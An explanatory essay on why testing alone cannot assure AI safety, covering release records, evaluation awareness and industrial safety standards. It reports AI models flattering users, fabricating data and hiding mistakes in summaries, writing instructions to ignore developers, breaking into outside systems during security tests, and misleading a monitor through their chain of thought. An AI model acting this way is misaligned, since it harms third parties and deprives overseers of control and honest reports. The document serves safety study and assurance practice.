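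Retraining often greatly reduces a failure that developers can measure, and agents are making it cheaper. The same retraining may reduce, worsen or have no effect on failures they can't measure. Training on health conversations reduced deception, for example, while training against hallucination weakened refusals, and researchers discovered each effect only by testing for it.

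## What developers' release records show

A developer eventually has to stop retraining and testing a model and decide whether to release it. After release, the developer can compare the pre-release evaluation results with what happened in use. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several such comparisons, mostly after something went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how this version passed the company's checks.

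The update combined several changes to post-training, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of a user. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked like an improvement. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, an effect that testing each change alone could not have shown.

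OpenAI also evaluated the combined model before release:

- Standard sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality gave generally good results.
- Safety evaluations mostly checked whether the model would help a malicious user, and how it answered questions on subjects such as suicide.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, and some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

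The only warning came from staff conversations, and it was vague. None of the testers had named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. OpenAI had to decide whether to act on the testers' unease or on the good figures. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

The user trial was poorly suited to settling the matter because its measures (thumbs ratings, preferences and patterns of use) included some of the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model that has learned to earn approval will probably do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its advice is good.

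OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the specification was not at fault. Staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems, but no pre-release evaluation measured sycophancy. The GPT-4o update is therefore a fairly good case for more testing, because a test for this known risk would probably have caught the problem.

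By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Engineers could restore the old version without knowing which change had caused the problem, but doing so also removed whatever the update had improved.

OpenAI then added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations. It said that problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality could now block a release on testers' judgement alone, even if the figures looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and conceded that its evaluations would never catch everything.

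### Three bugs outside the model

A few months later, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traced the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models, not to the models' weights.

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that engineers had configured for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to the way the company distributed traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour.
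- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that didn't belong in the answer, so a reply in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters.
- **A compiler fault.** New code for choosing the next word exposed an old bug in a compiler. As a result, the model's most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration.

Engineers fixed these ordinary faults in the usual way. They corrected the routing rule, withdrew the bad setting, and replaced the approximate calculation that had triggered the compiler bug with an exact one. They could explain why each repair should stop the failure.

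Anthropic's evaluations missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can produce one odd word and still answer a test question correctly. The scores were also noisy. If 0.8% of answers go wrong, a test score falls by at most 0.8 percentage points, and chance alone can easily move the score on a 500-question test by more than that. The faults overlapped in time and affected different platforms at different rates, which made users' complaints look inconsistent. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users had complained about.

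Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the servers that customers use. Even a well-designed evaluation can't detect a routing error if it runs on a separate, correctly configured server.

Faults in code are not always quicker to find. Anthropic took about a month to start correcting the misrouting, whereas OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. But Anthropic eventually identified a definite cause for each problem, while OpenAI could only suggest which of its changes might have combined to produce sycophancy.

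### Replaying real conversations

Pre-release evaluations often use questions that differ from what people type. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's attempt to narrow this gap. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and the older model's last reply, and have the new model write a reply in its place. This is an attempt to draw test inputs from the operational profile, the range of inputs a system receives in use and how often each occurs, as statistical testing requires.

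Another model checks the new replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed or harmful content, such as hate and advice on self-harm. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers use the share of bad replies in each category as a forecast. After the release, they take the same measurement on real replies to check the forecast.

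They used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, held between August 2025 and March 2026. For comparison, they used OpenAI's older "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests covered nine of the 20 categories of misbehaviour. With three changes from one version to the next, that made 27 cases in which both methods could predict whether a category would become more or less common.

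In 13 of those cases, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the older tests in seven (54%), which is close to chance. Three of the older tests' six mistakes concerned support for extremism, where they showed a failure rate of 0.0% for every version and so couldn't detect a change. Across all 27 cases, including those with little change, the simulation was right 20 times and the older tests 16 times.

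Predicting the actual rate is harder than predicting the direction. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
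| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent the results of its tools about three times as often as the previous model. Its forecast was poor for emotional reliance, the category in which the model encourages an unhealthy dependence on itself, which is similar to the problem with GPT-4o. The simulation forecast a slight decrease in this behavior, but the rate rose by a large amount.

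The biggest error was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which they expect to reduce. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

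The researchers had also preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming no change. The results didn't support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, it was closer in eight. The researchers had also improved their method after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the outcomes, so the forecasts were not quite made in advance.

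The simulation can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour, because a model searches the replies for anything the existing categories don't cover. When the researchers tried this on the simulated release of GPT-5.1, the model found calculator hacking, the only significant new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT conversations with these models. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search.

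Agents that use tools are harder to simulate. A tool's correct response may depend on files or websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools. When that model could look up the original files and earlier tool responses, a third model shown a real run and a simulated one did no better than chance at identifying the real one.

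OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times in a day of a billion messages. OpenAI therefore continues to use tests designed to provoke failures.

### When a model recognises a test

Deployment Simulation also helps with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Most ordinary software has no equivalent problem. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in use, in which case even a very large number of clean test results may reveal little about its behaviour in use.

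Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of standard tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The model seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified often came from people who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

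A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is in one unprompted. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In tests designed to reveal misalignment, the model wrote that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how people would oversee or grade its work in 62% to 76% of cases in those tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Such reasoning also seemed to influence its decisions more often in those tests than in simulated conversations.

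None of these figures shows how much misbehaviour the standard tests missed. A model might recognise every test and behave the same way regardless, but developers can't assume this, and a model's chain of thought doesn't always include everything that affects its answer.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, raised the same concern when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

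### Models that mistook the internet for a simulation

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations in which the model had to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. Anthropic had left out the safeguards that normally block such attacks, as developers usually do in these tests.

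The models were told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. They then attacked systems unrelated to the exercise. In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site and used it to get into a company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded and altered the records of a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's.

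The open connection was a configuration fault. Engineers can find such a fault, close the connection and check that it stays closed. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have occurred if the tests had been properly isolated.

The models' use of the connection was a fault in learned behaviour. Anthropic identified two recurring problems: the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. The behaviour also occurred without the configuration fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a test where the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

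Anthropic didn't separate the two kinds of fault so clearly at first. In July it described the incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, because the models' chains of thought kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later decided it shouldn't have relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

One experiment suggests why. Researchers took the responses that Mythos 5 had received from the systems it attacked and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had followed only 1% of its actions with a clear statement that the system was real. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model more often wrote that it might be, but continued at about the same rate. It abandoned its original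 route only when it was told unambiguously that it had reached the public internet.

Reminding Mythos 5 of its limits worked only briefly. In replays, the model stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a message stating which systems were in scope, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the message. A developer who tested such a reminder only at the moment of delivery would greatly overestimate its effectiveness.

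### Looking for the cause

In pre-release audits, Anthropic had found milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models, but the results did not point to anything this serious. The company had never tested a model on a security exercise that both contained mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Both conditions arose by accident, which is partly why nobody had thought to test them.

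The company then searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning. It considered several explanations:

- Mild forms appeared in about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes. But they didn't become more common as training went on, as one would expect if the rewards were directly encouraging them.
- In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These were concentrated in computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable because of flaws in the task.
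- Many training tasks really do take place in simulations, so models may have learned to assume one whenever they are uncertain.

Any of these may have contributed, but Anthropic found no single root cause and couldn't explain why the problem was particularly severe in Mythos 5.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included tasks with no legitimate solution, which rewarded it only for accepting failure. The version trained without those tasks scored slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the gap was no larger than the variation between earlier training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, a version trained more on such tasks later averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the version Anthropic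 chose.

OpenAI had made a similar decision about GPT-4o. In both cases the company had a weak sign that something was wrong and a strong sign that people liked the model, and it acted on the stronger one. More tests won't necessarily prevent this, because somebody still has to decide how much a small drop in a noisy score should count.

Anthropic has since added three scenarios to its pre-release evaluations. One is a misconfigured security exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted systems. Another gives the model tasks it can't complete without probing or breaking the limits around it. The third is based on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Anthropic also plans tests with thousands of steps and with several models working together.

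In the security exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Anthropic warns against reading these as rates for ordinary use, since the program running the test tries to draw out bad behaviour. A deeper difficulty is that the newer models took these actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. To test whether a model would wrongly assume that it is in a simulation, a developer has to either use a simulation or risk real damage.

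Monitoring is another safeguard, but the same bias can affect it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the chain of thought in the record led it to treat the incident as having no real stakes. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

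### OpenAI's six reports

On 16 September 2026, a week after Anthropic's assessment, OpenAI published six reports on misbehaviour it had observed in its models over the previous six months. They accompanied *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose such cases.

Two of the reports concern the summaries a model writes during a long task so that it can continue with a shorter record of its work. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes wrote instructions in these summaries to hide mistakes. One agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. OpenAI detected this kind of behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for the later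 GPT-6 Astra. An unreleased model related to Astra wrote instructions to disregard its developers' messages into 27 summaries. OpenAI discovered this three weeks after it happened and saw no obvious way the training could have rewarded it.

Other models used credentials they had found online or uploaded files to public sites without permission. Others exchanged notes between training runs that should have been separate, so those runs no longer counted as independent trials.

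Another case combined both kinds of fault. Several agents were building a spreadsheet together, but a misconfigured file system prevented them from opening each other's files. They got round this by putting the spreadsheet on a public website. OpenAI repaired the file system and later switched off live internet access during training. These changes remove the reason for the workaround and one way of doing it, but they don't show whether the models would respond more cautiously to the next obstacle.

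### What companies' own records leave out

OpenAI cautioned that its six reports are individual cases and don't measure how often its models misbehave, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. They also don't allow a comparison between companies, because a company that searches thoroughly and publishes everything will seem to have worse models than one that does neither.

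Even a thorough search can miss incidents. Anthropic found its first three by scanning about 141,000 test records, but it missed a group of records in which the models also had internet access. It didn't find the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August, after it had assembled records for METR. A later scan of about 481 million records found no other incidents as serious.

Companies also decide which events are worth reporting. In early September 2026, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had been writing to other people's websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The company said in a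 statement included in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had considered the episode similar to cases it had already shared, and that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

That may well be true, but nobody outside OpenAI could have questioned the judgement before the researchers found the posts. OpenAI still decides which cases qualify under the new framework, which sets publication deadlines of six working days for cases that are ready and up to 12 for those that need a closer look. Complicated cases follow a slower procedure.

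Outsiders can check some claims. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. That is better than guessing but less accurate than forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. Independent investigators can check more if a company gives them access. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to its records and staff for an investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

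### A release that tests stopped

Pre-release evaluations sometimes prevent a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

In 2025, OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the company tested for the behaviour that worried it and acted on the result, even though that meant giving up a planned product. Defenders of testing want the process to work this way. But the tests only found the fault. Withholding the model from the public doesn't fix it, and the company's own staff may still be using the model.

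OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways no pre-release evaluation had captured. OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model further, began monitoring whole runs instead of single actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. The company presents this as evidence for releasing models in stages, since each stage exposes problems while few people are affected.

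Releasing a model in stages helps only if the early stages are contained. The six cases OpenAI reported arose during training or evaluation, and Anthropic's four incidents happened during tests. The organisations whose systems Claude entered were not its users, and withholding the models from the public would not have protected them.

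## What safety standards require besides testing

OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves which tests to run before each release and which results would stop it. Makers of railway signals, chemical-plant controls and car brakes have less freedom, because regulators and customers usually expect them to follow a published safety standard. Committees of engineers write these standards and revise them as accidents and new technology expose gaps. Many of the pages cover testing, but a company that only tested its product would not comply with any of the standards described here.

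### Risk targets and required methods

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Before turning to the software, engineers who follow it identify the machine's hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and work out how far the safety system must reduce the risk. The required reduction determines a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a system that works continuously, SIL 1 requires less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 requires less than one in 100 million.

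Under the 3/n rule, supporting a SIL 4 claim would take 300 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine. IEC 61508 therefore supplements testing with a list of software development methods. It recommends them more strongly at higher SILs, on the assumption that careful work leaves fewer faults.

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. Engineers score each hazardous event for the severity of the injuries (1 to 3), how often drivers are in the situation (1 to 4) and how hard it is for them to keep control (1 to 3). A car braking fully on a motorway for no reason could score 3, 4 and 3, for a total of 10, which gives the highest level, ASIL D. A fault that matters only at walking pace might score 1, 4 and 2, for a total of 7, which gives the lowest level, ASIL A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

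Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the requirements derived from a hazard inherit its safety level (ASIL), which then determines how engineers must work. At ASIL C, for example, the standard highly recommends that software degrade gracefully after an error, and at ASIL D it also highly recommends independent parallel channels. Both are forms of fault tolerance, and a company can't replace them with more testing.

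According to Mohseni and colleagues, both standards require a complete analysis of hazards and risks, a documented architecture and design, a detailed development process, and verification of each component, the components together and the finished system. Testing is part of the last requirement.

### Hazards that arise without a fault

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour". This definition excludes a camera that works as designed but can't make out a cyclist against a low sun. In 2017, Salay and colleagues gave the example that drivers may stop watching the road because they overestimate automated steering, and may lose the skill to take over, although nothing has malfunctioned.

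The industry wrote ISO 21448 for such cases, as a provisional document in 2019 and a full standard in 2022. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns harm caused by a function's inadequate design or performance, or by misuse its makers could have foreseen. Uber's test car in Tempe had this kind of problem because its design made no provision for pedestrians away from a crossing.

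Engineers who apply ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. They reduce the known hazards by improving the driving function or restricting where it can be used. They also have to search for hazardous scenarios nobody has thought of, for example with long road trials and varied simulations. This is still testing, but its purpose is to find gaps in the specification, so testers can't only work through the requirements. At the end, somebody has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

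ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers cases where a trained model gives a wrong output even though no programmer made a mistake. Engineers have to derive safety requirements for the AI part from those for the whole vehicle. They have to specify and check the data, including where it came from, who labelled it and which situations it leaves out. They also have to design the vehicle to limit the damage from a wrong output, monitor the AI's performance after release, and assemble the evidence into an argument that the vehicle is safe.

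The document is a "publicly available specification", which ISO uses to publish guidance before it has agreed on a full standard. It applies only to road vehicles, so a company that makes chatbots or coding agents has no duty to follow it.

### How much of ISO 26262 applies to machine learning

In September 2017, Salay and colleagues examined the software part of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. That part lists 75 techniques, 34 of them for individual software components. They judged that about 40% of those 34, or roughly 14 techniques, could not apply to a trained machine-learning model. They left the other 41 techniques, which concern software architecture, out of that figure because they assumed that engineers would still write the architecture by hand. The figure is often repeated as though it covered software safety methods in general.

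The techniques that don't apply to neural networks are about code. One forbids using the same variable name for two purposes, and a neural network has no such names. Other techniques carry over unchanged, such as trying inputs at the edge of the permitted range. Engineers can also inject faults into a network by breaking connections or changing weights at random. A third group needs adapting. In a walk-through, colleagues read a program together step by step, which they can't do with weights.

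The figure depends on the three researchers' own classification, and it gives a naming rule the same weight as a technique that might prevent a crash, so it doesn't mean that 40% of the protection disappears. More worryingly, the highly recommended techniques that carried over unchanged were mostly those for the lower risk levels.

Salay and colleagues considered the training data a deeper problem. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can fully specify a component and check each stage of the work against the one before. But nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, and a set of example photographs is always incomplete. Engineers can still specify some properties. For example, if no pedestrian is over nine feet tall, a simple program can reject any detected pedestrian above that height. For high-risk functions, Salay and colleagues doubted that more training data could make errors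 rare enough, and wanted the standard to require fault tolerance. A system could compare two recognisers with different models and training data, or use ordinary software to restrict the trained part to actions known to be safe.

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki reviewed each requirement in the same part of the standard and proposed additions where they found gaps. They wrote that people were only beginning to understand how to use machine learning safely.

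No experiment has shown that following these standards prevents accidents. The grades in ISO 26262 show how strongly a committee recommends a technique, not how many failures it prevents. Cars have gained better brakes, airbags and driver assistance since the standard was published in 2011, so a fall in deaths would not show that the standard worked. Companies that follow it closely may also have been careful already. A fair comparison would need similar products built with and without the standard, and records of how much each was used and how much harm it caused.

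The agreement between standards is also weaker evidence than it looks. Standards in several industries require hazard analysis, but the car industry did not reach that conclusion independently, because it adapted its standard from IEC 61508. Still, the standards record what experienced engineers insisted on including, and those engineers did not consider testing a substitute for the other requirements.

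### A hazard analysis for an agent that deletes files

Leveson's method of hazard analysis, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is meant to find hazards that can arise even when every part works. Analysts treat safety as a control problem. They list the commands that people and programs in the system can give and ask when each would be dangerous.

Suppose the travel agency has a second AI agent clear its shared drive. The written requirement is to delete files that nobody has opened for a year, oldest first, until a fifth of the drive is free. The agent starts at 10 p.m., a backup copies new files at midnight, and a manager reads a report in the morning.

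Analysts first list the losses that the agency can't accept, such as losing records it needs, breaking privacy law, or having to stop work because the drive is full. They then name the hazards, which are states that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that a file somebody still needs no longer exists anywhere. Another is that a customer's data remains on the drive after she has exercised her right to have it erased.

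They then draw the control structure. Here, the manager commands the agent, the agent commands the storage system, and reports come back the other way. For each command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe: it isn't given when needed, it is given when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. They derive a constraint from each unsafe action.

For comparison, an ordinary functional test might use a practice drive with 100 files, half of them untouched for over a year. The tester checks that the agent deletes only the untouched files and stops when a fifth of the drive is free.

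| Unsafe action | Constraint | Would the functional test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps a passport scan that a customer has asked the agency to erase, because an employee opened it last month | Delete such files by the legal deadline, however recently someone opened them | No |
| The agent deletes the only record of a trip booked 13 months ago for next summer | Never delete files that belong to a trip still to come | No |
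| The agent deletes old contracts that an employee moved to the drive that afternoon, two hours before the backup | Never delete a file that the backup doesn't hold | No, unless the test includes the backup |
| The agent goes on deleting after a fifth of the drive is free | Stop at the target | Yes |

In the first three cases the agent follows the written requirement, so it passes. Once the analysts have written the constraints, testers can check those too.

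The last step is to ask why an unsafe action might happen. The agent might delete next summer's booking because the drive records when someone last opened a file, but not whether anyone still needs it. The agent might also treat a sentence in a document, such as "this folder is obsolete", as an instruction. The manager might approve a list of 4,000 file names without reading it. Training the agent better would help with only some of these causes.

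A holding area would help with all of them. The storage system could keep every deleted file there for 30 days and give the agent no permission to empty it. But this makes another hazard worse by delaying the erasure that privacy law requires, and testing the holding area and the erasure process separately wouldn't reveal the conflict. The agency would need a separate route for erasure requests, perhaps with a person confirming each one.

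STPA depends on what the analysts think of. If an agent can run any command on a computer, an analyst who lists only "delete" as a way to destroy a file would miss that the agent could also overwrite it or change its format. Placing the limit in the storage system is therefore safer than listing forbidden commands. STPA also doesn't estimate how often anything will happen. To get numbers, Dong and colleagues combined two older methods. They used a hazard and operability study to search systematically for hazards, then fault trees to work back from an accident to the combinations of causes that could produce it. This let them turn a safety target for a whole vehicle into an error rate for its classifier.

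### Safety cases

Analyses, test results and code reviews are not enough on their own to show that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe for use in a particular context. Safety-critical industries developed the practice of writing safety cases.

For the file-clearing agent, the main claim might be that it can safely work without a person approving each deletion. The agency could support this with four smaller claims:

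- The analysts have found the important hazards. The evidence is the STPA.
- The agent can't permanently destroy a file. The evidence is a review of the storage system's permissions, and failed attempts to get round them.
- The agent selects a needed file less than once in 1,000 deletions. The evidence is 3,000 realistic test deletions without a mistake.
- Somebody will notice a missing file within 30 days. There is no evidence for this.

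The last claim is probably false for next summer's booking, because the booking might go unchecked until the customer packs. A reviewer can see this gap, which the 3,000 clean tests would not have revealed, because the argument's assumptions have to be written down.

A written argument can also make people too confident. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for decades, and the work became largely a paperwork exercise.

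*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and offered safety cases as one way to do so. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that AI developers will find it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

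The argument would cover training methods, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would clean up flawed training tasks and track how often models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders would not see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its reasoning. Developers would also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. The guidelines don't cover releasing a model or using it inside the company.

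卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* how people would review the argument. Someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings.

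The dissent report is a sensible response to the kind of complacency that ruined the Nimrod case. But its writer and the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI, whereas IEC 61508 calls for an independent organisation to do the assessment at the standard's highest safety level. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the full proposal might not be enough but would be far better than existing practice. He also reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a standards body by early 2027.

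In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. OpenAI's leaders have since suggested that every developer show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they left open who would enforce this.

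### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby also want safety cases, but for whole systems in a particular use, not for models. They argue that testing is not enough because engineers must know how a critical system works, how it fails and why it has the properties its safety depends on. Nobody knows this about a trained model. They conclude that engineers should treat AI parts as untrusted, check them from outside while they run, and aim for the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

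How well these requirements work depends on how much of the system is AI. A self-driving car contains plenty of conventional engineering, so ordinary software can check some of the trained parts' outputs. A logistics system has a definite purpose, so engineers can work out the possible harms and how reliable each part must be. The requirements are harder to apply to a product that is little more than a wrapper around a language model, because the only available checker may be another AI. A general-purpose agent is harder still, since people often can't say what a correct result is until they see it.

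Bloomfield and Rushby expect training to be an imperfect remedy for language models, which have huge numbers of defects that are each rare. Adams found a similar pattern in IBM's software, where many faults appeared only once in thousands of years of use. Bloomfield and Rushby consider aligning opaque models intractable and want policymakers to require outside monitoring, separation between parts and fail-safe designs. They also regard a takeover by superintelligent AI as a remote danger that distracts from the harm that slightly better versions of existing systems could do.

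Developers who want to make the model itself safe have good reasons too. An outside check is easy to build when the limit is simple, like a cap on refunds. But if a coding agent changes 50 files, a checker has to decide whether those changes are what the customer wanted, which may be almost as hard as writing them. If the checker is another model, developers have to make that model behave well too.

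Containment can also fail. OpenAI wrote in November that the break-in at Hugging Face showed why developers shouldn't rely only on sandboxing, which isolates a model from other systems. OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave. Once customers give a model access to their computers, much of that isolation has to be removed, and the model's own behaviour matters more.

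Monitoring also depends on the model's behaviour. OpenAI points out that a model is easier to catch if it writes down its intention to cheat. Anthropic's monitor was outside Mythos 5 but not independent of it, because the monitor accepted the model's account of its own actions.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) concede that engineers must combine outside checks with efforts to make the AI parts trustworthy, because a guard that has to recognise other vehicles needs AI to see them. On the opposing side, InfoCom reports, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also concede that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

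The disagreement is therefore mainly about which protection to rely on most. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument is strongest where a guard can be much simpler than the model it checks.

### Do layers of protection fail together?

Both sides want several layers of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) shows why. If each safeguard fails a tenth of the time, the probability that ten independent safeguards all fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if all ten fail under exactly the same conditions, the probability is still one in ten.

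*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether versions of an ordinary program, written separately from one specification, fail independently. Engineers had proposed running such versions side by side and taking a majority vote. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million inputs.

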